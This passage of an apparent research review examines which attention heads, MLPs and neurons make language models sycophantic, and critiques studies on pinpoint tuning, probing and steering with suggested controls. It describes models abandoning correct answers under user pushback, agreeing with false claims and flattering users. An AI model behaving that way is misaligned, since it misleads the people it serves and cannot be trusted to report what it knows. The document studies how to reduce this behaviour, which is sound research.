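Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons make the model second-guess what came before, so that it corrects a user's false statement but also retracts its own correct answer. A simpler explanation is that the neurons push the model to begin its reply with "No". Without them, the model replied to a challenge with "Yes, I am absolutely sure". Asked to confirm that the capital of France is London, it began "Yes, that is correct", then explained that London is in the United Kingdom and that the French capital is Paris. Losing the push towards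 "No" would produce both replies, and the researchers had selected the neurons partly because they had this effect.

The paper's random-neuron comparison concerns refusals of harmful requests in Qwen3-4B. Zeroing 50 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for refusing by 64%, while zeroing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. The contrast makes the selection method more credible, but it isn't a control for the sycophancy results in the 2B model.

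### How heads and MLPs could share the work

Only attention heads can bring the user's opinion to the last prompt token, so they would still be necessary even if one MLP were decisive. The MLP could act before them, by turning the user's words into a representation that opinion heads can copy. It could also act after them, by helping to turn a reference to the user's option into an answer letter, or by strengthening one reply relative to another.

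Editing weights cannot show which of these happens, because the altered weights operate at every token position. In Gemma-2-9B, O'Brien and colleagues tuned MLPs in eleven layers between 5 and 33. Chen, Ying and colleagues found that answer retrieval begins at layer 28 in the instruction-tuned model, and eight of the eleven layers come before that. The tuning could have changed how the model represents the opinion, how it chooses an answer, or both.

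Liu and colleagues found some evidence that attention and MLPs play different roles. They compared the weights of Qwen2.5-7B with those of its instruction-tuned version, and every change above their detection threshold was in the attention matrices. They infer that training changed how attention routes signals through existing MLP neurons. Many smaller changes to the MLPs could still have a combined effect, but the finding fits poorly with Noël's view that instruction tuning makes truthfulness and compliance compete within the same MLP weights.

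The neurons involved may also do more than make models defer to users. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) searched four models for the neurons and heads that lead them to abandon a right answer under pressure, and for those that lead them to correct a wrong answer after seeing evidence. The two sets of neurons overlapped substantially, as did the two sets of heads. We would expect this overlap if the MLPs process any incoming reason to revise an answer.

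Noël's edit might change the model's answer even if the user's opinion never altered what passed through the matrix. That would reconcile the result with Sun and colleagues' finding that MLP layers contribute little. Measuring the signal along Noël's dominant direction with and without the user's opinion would be a simple first check. If the signal is the same in both runs, the matrix is not carrying the opinion's effect.

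If the signal differs, path patching could test whether the opinion heads act through the MLP. Researchers would run a prompt with a wrong opinion, replace the opinion heads' outputs with those from the plain run, and hold a later MLP's output at the last token to its value from the opinion run. If the wrong answer persists, the heads act largely through that MLP, and the two accounts describe successive steps. If the right answer returns, the heads have another route to the output. For an MLP in an earlier layer, researchers would instead patch its output at the user's words and measure whether the opinion heads' outputs change.

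The same test on the label-swapped prompts would show whether the MLP has any special connection with opinions. Holding a late MLP fixed could preserve a wrong answer merely because the MLP's output already contains that answer. If so, holding it fixed should preserve the old letter just as well when only the labels have changed.

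## Different kinds of user pressure use different components

Models abandon correct answers even when a user only asks "Are you sure?", which gives the opinion heads no answer to carry. Chen, Ying and colleagues tested whether the same early heads are responsible. They compared two conversations in which the model first answers correctly and the user replies "I don't think that's right." In one, the user then adds "I believe the answer is (B)", and in the other, "Are you sure?" Both challenges come in the second turn, so the number of turns cannot explain a difference between them.

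As in their earlier multi-round test, the researchers patched each head's output from the first answer into the second. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the early heads' scores in the two conversations correlated at only 0.27, and the two top-ten lists shared four heads. Across the formats that indicate an answer, the correlation was at least 0.73 and the top-ten lists shared eight heads.

Four shared heads is still far more than chance. Two random sets of ten from Llama's 544 early heads would share an average of

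10 × 10 / 544 ≈ 0.18

Pushback therefore engages a mostly different set of early heads, but not a completely separate one.

Llama changed its answer under pushback on 38.6% of the questions it could reliably answer, Mistral on 10.7% and Gemma on 0.8%. Gemma's 12 usable examples were too few for patching, so the finding rests on Llama and Mistral, which showed the same pattern. Gemma gave in to stated opinions often enough for the earlier patching experiments but almost never gave in to doubt alone. A general tendency to yield would not explain that difference by itself, though naming an answer may put more pressure on the model than expressing doubt.

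### Whether the pushback heads suppress the original answer

Some heads scored negatively when the user stated an opinion but positively when the user pushed back. These scores suggest that the same head can help preserve the right answer in the first case and contribute to the switch away from it in the second.

Chen, Ying and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress the model's original answer. Pushback doesn't name an alternative for a head to promote, so lowering the original answer's score is a natural way for a head to change the reply. Linear probes provide some support for this conclusion, since several of the heads strongly encode the correct answer after the pushback.

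The probe result is ambiguous because the prompt by then contains the model's own first answer, "(D)". A head that copied this letter would encode the correct answer whether it supported that answer or suppressed it. The positive patching scores favour suppression, but the patch uses output from an earlier point in the conversation, so it also removes anything the head does simply because there is a second turn. A neutral second turn would control for this. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) includes a neutral line in its behavioural trials for a similar reason.

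Two further tests would be more direct. Multiplying the heads' outputs by the output matrix would show whether the heads themselves lower the score of "(D)", but would miss any effect that passes through later components. Ablating the heads would show whether the model keeps its answer without them.

If pushback only suppresses the original answer's score, the model should usually switch to the option that ranked second in the first round. Frequent switches to a lower-ranked option would suggest that another component promotes the replacement.

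### Where a reversal can be detected

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, by Genadi and colleagues, tests almost the same pushback on two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models gave free-form answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which people often hold false beliefs, and the user replied "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma reversed 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama reversed 51.7%.

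The researchers trained linear probes to distinguish reversals from replies that kept the correct answer. In Gemma, probe accuracy peaked at 99.6% in the residual stream (layer 15) and 97.3% in the MLPs (around layer 10). Among individually probed attention heads, only a small group in the middle layers gave high accuracy.

They then steered each type of component away from sycophancy along the direction its probe had found. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that the models reversed.

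| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| MLP, random direction | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the MLPs worked no better than steering them in a random direction, even though the MLP probes were nearly perfect. The attention heads were clearly the best place to intervene, at least with directions found by probes. Steering the heads also changes the residual stream, because the heads add their outputs to it, so the signal isn't missing from the stream. The probe trained on the residual stream must have found a direction that predicts reversals without controlling them.

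While Gemma apologises and gives its second answer, the 32 heads with the highest probe accuracy concentrate their attention on the user's disagreement and the apology, whereas the 32 with the lowest spread theirs more evenly over the conversation. Genadi and colleagues suggest that the high-ranking heads carry the user's doubt into the reply. However, the disagreement and the apology are also the most recent text, so heads that attend mainly to nearby tokens would show the same pattern. Blocking the heads' attention to the disagreement would test whether it affects the reply.

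A model can also apologize without changing its answer. In one example, the steered model still told the user "My apologies", but then repeated its correct answer that the T-Rex lived closer in time to humans than to the Stegosaurus.

Genadi and colleagues compared their sycophancy directions with truthfulness directions from earlier work on single questions. About a third of the top 32 heads were the same, and the two directions within each head were weakly opposed on average (cosine similarity of −0.22). Some opposition is expected because reversing a correct answer produces a false one. Steering Gemma towards truthfulness, which strengthens a general truth signal, made both its first and second answers more accurate but did not reduce how often it reversed a correct one. This makes it harder to extend Pandey's account to pushback.

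### Separating agreement from praise

Pressure can also produce different sycophantic behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared sycophantic agreement with praise and with genuine agreement, where the user is right. The tests used arithmetic problems and simple factual questions that the models could answer correctly. In one example, a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model may accept the claim, call the user brilliant, or do both.

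The researchers computed a direction for each behaviour by averaging the residual-stream vectors of examples that showed it and subtracting the average of those that didn't. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both agreement directions at every layer. The two agreement directions were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but the similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25 before rising again in the last layers.

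Steering along the praise direction mostly changed praise. In Llama-3.1-8B, it changed the rate of praise by an average of 39 percentage points across layers, and the kind of agreement it affected more changed by 8 points. This is good evidence that a model could become less flattering but remain just as likely to accept a user's mistakes.

The evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate is weaker. Before steering, the models agreed with every correct claim and almost no incorrect ones. Steering towards sycophantic agreement therefore couldn't make genuine agreement more common, and steering away from genuine agreement couldn't make sycophantic agreement much rarer. A single direction that controlled willingness to agree would produce the same results. The directions may also diverge in later layers because one kind of reply is true and the other false.

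Vennemeyer and colleagues ran a harder test on TruthfulQA, where 49.8% of the model's replies agreed with misinformation before steering. Steering along the sycophantic direction changed that rate 4.5 times as much as it changed the most affected other behaviour. But genuine agreement made up only 6.2% of replies, so it could not have fallen much.

Vennemeyer and colleagues' results help explain why other researchers have steered "sycophancy" successfully with a single vector. A vector averaged over mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour in the mix, so it can change several behaviours at once even if they arise separately. Vennemeyer and colleagues studied only the residual stream, so their work doesn't identify the heads or MLPs that produce each behaviour.

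### Three modes of yielding to social pressure

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy by the apparent motive for yielding. They propose three modes, based on a standard model of human personality:

- passive affiliative, which means agreeing to preserve warmth and harmony
- strategic ingratiation, which means flattering people to win approval
- defensive conflict-avoidant, which means yielding to escape disapproval

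They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager asking for approval of misleading quarterly results. They used a system prompt to instruct the model to respond either as a person with one of the three tendencies or as a neutral person. The situations don't have checkable answers, so the tendencies are broader than sycophantic agreement.

Another language model, given only the replies, identified which persona had produced them 57.8% of the time. Linear probes on Gemma's internal vectors separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards. However, the personas were part of the prompt, so the probes might have detected the instructions. When the researchers removed the personas and used only the situation to create pressure, probes at layer 18 still reached 96.7%. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that regularities in the wording of the situations might explain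 such results.

They then zeroed each of the 96 heads in six of the model's 42 layers, one at a time. They called a head selective for a mode if zeroing it changed the model's next-token probabilities more than 1.5 times as much in that mode as it did on average in the other two. They found 26 heads selective for the passive affiliative mode and none for either of the others.

The count of 26 may be inflated, because removing a head may disturb the model's predictions more easily in the passive affiliative mode than in other modes. Jain and colleagues list individual results for six heads at layer 22, and all six had their largest effect in this mode, including heads that the paper treats as general.

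Even in that mode, zeroing the top ten heads together had only 4.4% of the effect of zeroing a whole layer's output, compared with 1.6% for strategic ingratiation and 1.7% for the conflict-avoidant mode. Jain and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread out. But zeroing a whole layer disrupts far more than sycophancy, including the model's ability to write coherent sentences, so a few heads could control sycophancy and still account for a small share of that effect. Measuring how sycophantic the replies became after zeroing the ten heads would be more informative.

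### Compact representations and spread-out computation

Strategic ingratiation has the most compact representation of the three modes. Jain and colleagues averaged the difference between its layer 18 vectors and the neutral persona's, and kept only the part along eight directions. Adding that part to neutral runs recovered about 98% of the change in behaviour. Yet they found no head selective for this mode.

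The two results are compatible because every component adds its output to the same residual stream, so many components can contribute to a single direction. Suppose 100 components each write 0.1 along one direction, for a total of 10. A probe can easily read the total, and adding 10 along that direction in another run can reproduce the behaviour. Removing any one component only reduces the total to 9.9.

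Removing the direction itself may also have little effect. Jain and colleagues removed 32 directions associated with strategic ingratiation from runs prompted with that persona. At every layer they tested, this caused less than 2% of the disturbance that zeroing the whole layer caused. Later layers could have rebuilt the signal from the persona description still in the prompt, or used another copy of the information.

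Probes and steering therefore cannot establish that few components produce a behaviour. Chen, Ying and colleagues have better evidence for a compact mechanism because they patched individual heads. Jain and colleagues' findings don't contradict that evidence, because a persona affects the tone and content of an entire reply, which probably involves more components than repeating a user's claim about one question.

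### A few mechanisms or very many

In the stated-opinion experiments, largely the same early heads carried the opinion in all four formats, which suggests that different ways of applying pressure can share a mechanism. Which components the model uses may depend mainly on whether the user indicates an answer at all.

The two routes could also converge later in the network. After pushback, the model still has to produce an answer letter, and it may use the same answer retrieval heads as it does after a stated opinion. Chen, Ying and colleagues compared only the early heads. Comparing the late heads' scores under pushback and under a stated opinion would show whether both routes share a final stage.

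Behavioural results also suggest that many differences in how users word their pressure are superficial. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models in conversations where the user pressed a claim. Models adopted the claim 15.0% of the time when the user just repeated it, and slightly less often when the user relied on fallacies or emotional appeals. The difficulty of checking the claim mattered much more. The similar rates give little reason to expect a separate mechanism for each style of argument, though they don't prove that the models used the same heads.

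The number of mechanisms might differ between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared two ways a model can give in to pushback. It can accept a false claim it had corrected, or drop a neutral position and endorse the user's opinion.

| Measure | Gemma-3-12B-IT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
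| AUROC of the factual probe on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| AUROC of the opinion probe on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The two behaviours look similar inside Gemma but quite different inside Llama. Baez and colleagues recorded the vectors at the end of the reply, so part of this contrast could come from how each model words its agreement. Still, Chen, Ying and colleagues did most of their detailed work on the same Llama model, Llama-3.1-8B, and its division between kinds of sycophancy may not be typical.

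### What this means for an edit tested on one format

Silencing the opinion heads has a good chance of working on reworded stated opinions, because the same heads carry them, but there is no similar reason to expect it to work on pushback. Editing the pushback heads might even make the model more likely to accept a wrong answer the user states, since some of those heads appear to help preserve the right answer in that case.

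Resistance learned in training can also transfer unevenly. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make five models resist pressure, then tested them on forms of pressure not used in training. Sycophancy fell by 15 to 17 percentage points when the user suggested an answer, but by only 0 to 4 points when the user asked "Are you sure?" Some of that difference could be due to different starting rates, since models that rarely gave in to one form of pressure had less room to improve on it.

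Chen, Huang and colleagues developed pinpoint tuning on cases where users push back on a model's answers, so its success doesn't establish that it would also reduce sycophantic agreement with opinions users state.

Shapira and colleagues used a design that can detect when an edit works on one kind of user pressure but fails on another. They selected the weights to disable using one group of user statements and reserved three other groups for testing. The test groups contained close paraphrases, more natural wording such as "My draft solution gives (B)", and different strategies, including "I'd be pleased if you said (B)" and "Are you sure?" The results for pushback need to be reported separately, because an average over all the test prompts could look good even if the edit did nothing when the user only expressed doubt.

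## Whether fine-tuning works because the right heads were found

Pinpoint tuning retrains the attention heads that path patching ranks highest for a behaviour and freezes every other weight. Chen, Huang and colleagues introduced it in 2024, testing it mainly on the chat versions of Llama-2 and on Mistral-7B. After tuning, the models kept most of their right answers when users objected without giving a reason, and they lost little of their ability in reasoning, arithmetic and coding. Later researchers cite this as a finding about where sycophancy is located in a model. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), for example, lists the tuned heads among the locations that studies have identified.

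The result could support the claim that training a small part of a model protects its other abilities, and also the claim that sycophancy falls because these particular heads cause it. Training a small part might protect other abilities even if the researchers had picked the wrong heads, so showing that these heads cause sycophancy requires a comparison with training other heads.

### Ranking heads by their effect on an apology

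Chen, Huang and colleagues scored each head by path patching its output from a prompt in which the user agrees with the model's answer into one in which the user doubts it. They measured how this changed the balance between "Apologies" and "Yes" as the start of the reply, averaged over all pairs of prompts:

F = logit of "Apologies" / (logit of "Apologies" + logit of "Yes")

effect of the head = (F after patching − F before) / F before

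In Llama-2-13B, the two strongest heads lowered F by 5.1% (layer 31, head 35) and 3.8% (layer 16, head 39). About 4% of the model's 1,600 heads had a noticeable effect.

The percentages mean little, because F is a ratio of raw logits. Suppose the two logits are 20 and 15, and patching lowers the first to 18, an effect of −4.5%. If every logit were 10 higher, the next-token probabilities would be the same, but the same patch would have an effect of −3.1%. This is a bigger problem for comparing effects between models than for ranking heads on the same prompts.

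Path patching holds the other heads fixed, so the ranking also favours heads that affect the logits directly or through MLPs. An early head that moved information about the user's doubt to the last token for later heads to use would score low, even if the apology depended on it.

The top 64 heads gave 46% of their attention to the user's challenge, compared with 15% for the other heads. Chen, Huang and colleagues see this as some confirmation that the heads are involved in sycophancy. But the ranking compares two prompts that differ only in the challenge, so it will tend to select heads that attend to the challenge.

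### Fewer apologies and a smaller gain in accuracy

To check the ranking, the researchers mean-ablated the heads in order, replacing their outputs with averages from the prompts in which the user agrees. Llama-2-13B's rate of apologising fell from 100% to 18%. Its accuracy after the challenge rose from 30% to 44% according to the paper's text, or 40% according to a figure caption.

One reason for the difference is that apologising and changing an answer are separate behaviours. When challenged on questions it had answered correctly, Mistral-7B admitted a mistake 95% of the time but changed its answer only 36% of the time. Adding examples of good behaviour to Qwen-14B's prompt raised the share of right answers it kept from 43% to 77%, even though it admitted mistakes slightly more often. The heads that Chen, Huang and colleagues selected affect the word "Apologies", so ablating them could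 remove the apology without stopping the model from changing its answer.

The accuracy gain is also larger than it looks, because Llama-2-13B answered only 49% of the questions correctly before the challenge. The challenge lowered its accuracy by about 19 percentage points. A rise to 44% recovers nearly three quarters of that loss and a rise to 40% recovers about half, so the discrepancy between the text and the caption changes the estimate of how well the knockout worked.

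Accuracy after the challenge depends on how many right answers the model keeps and how many wrong answers it corrects. Before ablation, the model kept just 19% of its right answers, which accounts for about 9 points of its 30% accuracy after the challenge. The other 21 points must come from wrong answers that it corrected. Ablation could preserve more right answers and also prevent some of these corrections, and accuracy would reflect only the net result. The share of right answers that the model keeps is a better measure. The paper calls it truthfulness and uses it to evaluate the tuned models.

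### Training the selected heads

The training questions came from MMLU, MATH, AQuA and TriviaQA. In some examples, the assistant answers correctly, and when the user challenges it, it explains the answer and stands by it. In others, it answers incorrectly, and after the challenge it explains the right answer and admits its mistake. The model therefore learns to respond differently depending on whether its first answer was right. GPT-4 paraphrased the challenges and the start of the replies to make the examples more varied.

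Chen, Huang and colleagues trained the top 32 heads in the 7B models, the top 64 in Llama-2-13B and the top 192 in Llama-2-70B. They updated each head's query, key, value and output matrices, but only the query and output matrices in Mistral and Llama-2-70B, where groups of heads share keys and values. In Llama-2-13B, they trained 168 million of the model's 13 billion weights. Training was more than three times as fast as full fine-tuning, but that speedup doesn't depend on which heads they chose.

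The table compares this with other ways of training Llama-2-13B. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them, in this case throughout the network. GSM8K is a benchmark of arithmetic word problems.

| Training | Right answers kept after pushback | Accuracy before pushback | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.89% | 48.96% | 33.89% |
| Full fine-tuning | 84.06% | 34.27% | 25.32% |
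| Pinpoint tuning, top 64 heads | 86.72% | 46.99% | 35.48% |
| LoRA | 79.66% | Not given | 37.91% |
| LoRA on the top 64 heads only | 86.21% | Not given | 36.92% |
| 64 random heads | 74.05% | 49.49% | Not given |

### Random heads achieve most of the gain

The random heads are the best test of whether the choice of heads matters. Their share of the gain from pinpoint tuning is

(74.05 − 18.89) / (86.72 − 18.89) = 55.16 / 67.83 ≈ 0.81

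Training 64 randomly chosen heads produced about 81% of the improvement. Overlap with the selected heads is unlikely to explain this, since a random set of 64 would contain only two or three of the top 64 on average.

Chen, Huang and colleagues emphasise that the random sets of heads were less reliable. Across five random draws, the share of right answers the model kept had a standard deviation of 4.73 points, and the selected heads did better than a typical random set by more than two and a half standard deviations. After pinpoint tuning, the model abandoned about 13% of its right answers, compared with 26% after training random heads.

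The ranking is most useful when few heads are trained. Training the top 8 heads raised the share of correct answers the model kept to 37.51%, and training the top 16 raised it to 69.00%, not far below the result for 64 random heads. Random sets of 8 or 16 heads would be a stricter comparison, because fewer trainable weights give the model fewer other ways to learn the behaviour.

Fine-tuning randomly chosen heads can work because training can give a head a new function, whereas ablation tests only what the head already contributes. A head that played no part in sycophancy could learn to detect a challenge and add a signal in favour of the original answer, which would counteract the heads that favour giving in. The neuron-level tuning by O'Brien and colleagues fits this explanation, since two quite different selections of weights worked about equally well.

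LoRA achieved about 90% of the gain from pinpoint tuning without selecting any heads. Restricting LoRA to the top 64 heads raised the share of right answers the model kept to 86.21%, which Chen, Huang and colleagues take as evidence that their selection helps. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't include LoRA restricted to 64 random heads.

Another of their experiments is close to a useful control. They used path patching to find 64 heads important for mathematics and trained those heads on mathematical problems. GSM8K accuracy rose from 33.89% to 43.52%, while the share of right answers kept under pushback rose only from 18.89% to 23.78%. Both the training data and the heads differ from those in the sycophancy experiment, so the small effect on sycophancy could be due to either. Training the mathematics heads on the sycophancy data would separate these two explanations. It would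 also be a harder test than training random heads, because the mathematics heads already have an important function.

### What protects the model's other abilities

Full fine-tuning did more damage than pinpoint tuning despite being shorter. In Llama-2-13B, it ran for 120 steps and pinpoint tuning for 240, with the same number of examples per step. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also at least as high for pinpoint tuning. The paper gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ in its text and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in its appendix, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning. The extra training might help explain why pinpoint tuning did slightly better on sycophancy, but not why it preserved arithmetic ability, since more training would normally do more damage.

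The protection doesn't seem to depend on choosing the right heads. Accuracy before pushback was 49.49% after training random heads and 46.99% after training the selected ones. LoRA preserved arithmetic better than pinpoint tuning did, even though it altered the whole network.

Changing few weights does not by itself protect a model's other abilities, though. Chen, Huang and colleagues also tried DARE, which randomly discards most of the weight changes in a fully fine-tuned model and enlarges the rest to compensate. They discarded 98.71% of the changes, leaving about as many altered weights as in pinpoint tuning. GSM8K accuracy was only 26.91%, almost as low as after full fine-tuning. DARE is designed to preserve the fine-tuned model's behaviour, and it evidently preserved the damage too. How training limits the changes seems to matter more than how many weights change.

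The results for Qwen suggest another explanation for the damage in Llama and Mistral. The GSM8K columns show percentage-point changes from the untuned model, and the last two columns show the share of correct answers the model kept under pushback.

| Model | Learning rate, full fine-tuning | GSM8K, full | GSM8K, pinpoint | Answers kept, full | Answers kept, pinpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | −10.1 | −1.2 | 80.0% | 80.3% |
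| Llama-2-13B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | −8.6 | +1.6 | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | −4.3 | +1.7 | 86.1% | 91.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | −10.2 | +1.1 | 78.5% | 84.7% |
| Qwen-7B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | −0.8 | −1.5 | 81.6% | 80.7% |
| Qwen-14B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | −0.2 | −1.4 | 81.3% | 86.5% |
| Qwen-72B | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | +0.2 | −0.2 | 89.1% | 89.6% |

In the Qwen models, full fine-tuning hardly affected arithmetic and reduced sycophancy about as much as pinpoint tuning did, except in the 14B model, where pinpoint tuning did clearly better. On code generation, Qwen-72B lost about 4 points with either method. Chen, Huang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's original training made it more robust. But they also fine-tuned Qwen with a learning rate five to ten times lower than the one they used for Llama and Mistral. Full fine-tuning of Llama at that lower rate would show whether the damage came from training every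 weight or from updates that were too large.

Some of the damage may be to the format of the answers rather than to the model's knowledge. After full fine-tuning, Mistral's accuracy on the reasoning benchmark StrategyQA fell from 65.76% to 8.21%. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that had only lost the relevant knowledge should still get about half right. Mistral had probably stopped answering in the expected form. Pinpoint tuning avoided the drop in accuracy, which was 66.72%.

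The published accuracies imply that pinpoint tuning made Llama-2-13B less likely to correct its wrong answers after pushback, a drawback that these benchmarks don't measure. The implied correction rate fell from about 41% to about 13%, even though the training data included examples of admitting mistakes. Many of the original corrections were probably lucky, since a model that changes nearly every answer will sometimes switch to the right one. Still, the tuned model was less likely to change its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

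### Little transfer to opinion surveys

Chen, Huang and colleagues also tested the tuned Llama-2-13B on survey questions in which users reveal their views on language-processing research, philosophy or politics. The model picked the answer that matched the user's view 83.46% of the time before pinpoint tuning and 81.29% afterwards. This drop of about two points leaves the behaviour almost intact, though the researchers present it as generalisation beyond the training set.

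The limited transfer to stated opinions seems to fit the finding of Chen, Ying and colleagues that pushback and stated opinions engage largely different early heads. If the selected heads matter only for pushback, training them should do little for stated opinions. However, full fine-tuning could have changed any head, and it reduced agreement only to 80.73%. The limited transfer therefore probably comes from the training data, which contained only pushback, rather than from the choice of heads. The surveys also have no objectively right answers, so the training didn't teach the model how to respond to them.

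O'Brien and colleagues found even less transfer when they used pinpoint tuning as a baseline for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Agreement on the philosophy and politics surveys changed by less than one point in both models. They tuned 48 heads, nearly a quarter of the 2B model's 208, so the selection was hardly too narrow.

Other tests in the same comparison gave mixed results. Acceptance of delusional statements fell from 2.90 to 2.50 in the 2B model and from 3.00 to 2.30 in the 9B model. The tendency to side with the user over a friend fell in the 9B model but rose in the 2B model. The comparison didn't include randomly chosen heads, so it can't show whether any of these changes depended on which heads were selected.

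### Training the selected heads or all of them

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) provides a closer comparison. It mainly presents a reinforcement-learning method that needs no correct answers, but it also tests pinpoint tuning as a baseline on SmolLM3-3B. The model answered true-or-false questions, with or without a statement in which the user argued against the correct answer. This pressure is closer to a stated opinion than to "Are you sure?"

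The researchers ranked the model's 576 heads by path patching between the two versions of each question, and selected 32. Their measure of the model's preference for the sycophantic answer was 0.43 with the selected heads zeroed and 0.59 with 32 random heads zeroed as a control. The selected heads therefore contribute more to sycophancy than random ones, at least as the model normally operates.

They did not train the random heads, but they did train all the heads with LoRA on the same 1,600 examples they used for the selected heads. They tested both methods on 100 held-out questions, first with the training prompt and then with a different prompt that also asked the model to predict how often other responses would give a particular answer. The flip rate is how often the user's statement changed the model's answer.

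| Training of SmolLM3-3B | Flip rate, training prompt | Flip rate, other prompt | Plain accuracy, training prompt | Plain accuracy, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 27% | 97% | 91% |
| LoRA on 32 selected heads | 3% | 19% | 99% | 76% |
| LoRA on all heads | 1% | 2% | 98% | 97% |

With the training prompt, tuning 32 heads and tuning all the heads worked about equally well, and the difference of two questions in a hundred is too small to be meaningful. With the other prompt, the model with 32 tuned heads was still sycophantic and had got much worse at answering plain questions. All its answers were readable, so formatting doesn't explain the errors. Tuning all the heads removed the sycophancy under both prompts and preserved accuracy on plain questions.

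Mytsyk and colleagues conclude that tuning 32 heads on a single instruction format teaches the model a behaviour that does not transfer. This result casts doubt on both claims about pinpoint tuning. If the 32 heads caused the sycophancy, correcting them should have helped under either prompt, unless the model uses different heads under the other prompt. Training few weights also did not protect the model's ability to answer ordinary questions once the instructions changed.

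The evidence is limited because each method had only one training run and the learning rate was twice as high for the selected heads. The higher rate could have made those heads overfit to the training format. The researchers also trained only the query and output matrices of the selected heads, but all four kinds of matrix when they trained every head. Training 32 random heads with the same settings as the selected ones would show whether the poor transfer comes from the particular heads or from training so few.

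### Locating a behaviour and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) warns against inferring the location of a behaviour from a successful edit. It studies edits to facts stored in language models and finds differences between where causal tests locate a fact and where editing works. According to the paper, a successful edit at the location those tests suggest doesn't show whether editing works better where the causal effect is stronger, whether the component there has to change at all, or whether it is the best place to edit.

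Pinpoint tuning fairly clearly doesn't depend on changing the selected heads much, because tuning random heads removes most of the sycophancy while the selected ones hardly change. It is less certain whether tuning works better on heads with stronger causal effects. Results improved as Chen, Huang and colleagues trained more of the top heads, but each step also added trainable weights. Separately training groups of the same size, such as the heads ranked 1 to 64 and those ranked 65 to 128, would isolate the effect of rank. The selected heads did better than an average random set, but some other set could do better still, so they may not be the best place to edit.

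Chen, Huang and colleagues tested the link more directly by repeating path patching on the tuned model. The five heads that had most affected the apology now had smaller effects, with the effect of head 39 in layer 16 falling from 3.77% to 0.64%. They conclude that pinpoint tuning works by reducing these heads' direct effect on sycophancy.

However, the measure may no longer track sycophancy after tuning. It compares "Apologies" with "Yes", but the training replies open with phrases such as "Sorry for any ambiguity" whether the model then keeps its answer or abandons it. In one of the paper's examples, the tuned model opens with those words and then maintains its correct answer that Everest is the highest mountain. If the first word no longer predicts what the model will do, a head's influence on that word could shrink for reasons unrelated to how the model decides. Repeating the test on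 a model with 64 random heads tuned would help check this. If the original heads' effects shrank just as much in that model, the reduction would come from the new style of reply and would not be evidence that tuning had fixed the source of the sycophancy.

Scaling a head up or down tests its existing role more directly than retraining it, because scaling can't give a new function to a head that carries nothing relevant to sycophancy. *CAUSM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method of this type. It attributes sycophancy to spurious correlations between the user's preferences and the model's output, where the model relies on the preference as a cue even though it doesn't make an answer correct. To weaken this reliance, *CAUSM* reweights the attention heads in the intermediate layers. It then adjusts the representations inside the heads along a direction identified by causal analysis,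 much as *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* steers heads found by probing.

Li and colleagues report that their method outperforms competing methods on a range of language tasks. This supports the method's usefulness but doesn't establish that the reweighted heads are the right ones. Assigning the same weights to randomly chosen heads in the same layers would test this. The reweighting would also need to be tested separately from the adjustment within heads, because that adjustment can add information a head did not previously carry.

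Reversing pinpoint tuning, by freezing the top 64 heads and training a similar number of the others, would be a stronger test of necessity than tuning random heads. If the model stopped giving in, researchers could then ablate the trained heads to help find out how the training worked. If the sycophancy returned, that would suggest that the frozen heads still pushed the model to give in and that the new training had only been counteracting them.

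## What an edit does to knowledge and to the proper use of what users say

An edit that makes a model less sycophantic can also make it less useful, by damaging what the model knows or by stopping it from using correct information that users provide. Showing that an edit leaves knowledge and helpfulness intact therefore takes four separate tests.

| Test | What the edited model should still do | Studies that report it |
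|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | Answer the same questions correctly when no user opinion is present | Chen, Ying and colleagues; Chen, Huang and colleagues; Sun and colleagues; Shapira and colleagues |
| General benchmarks | Do as well as before at other tasks, such as reading and coding | Chen, Huang and colleagues; Shapira and colleagues |
| Correct corrections | Replace a wrong answer when the user gives the right one | Shapira and colleagues |
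| Legitimate information | Use documents, tool results and other facts in the prompt | Shapira and colleagues; Sun and colleagues, in part |

Chen, Ying and colleagues tested only plain accuracy after removing opinion heads. Pandey similarly measured accuracy on true-or-false statements. Sun and colleagues' test with web documents only partly counts, because it had no correct choice. Among the MLP studies, Noël reports some effects on reasoning, while O'Brien and colleagues report no benchmark of general ability. Shapira and colleagues covered all four tests, but they zeroed individual weights instead of whole heads or neurons.

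### What plain accuracy leaves out

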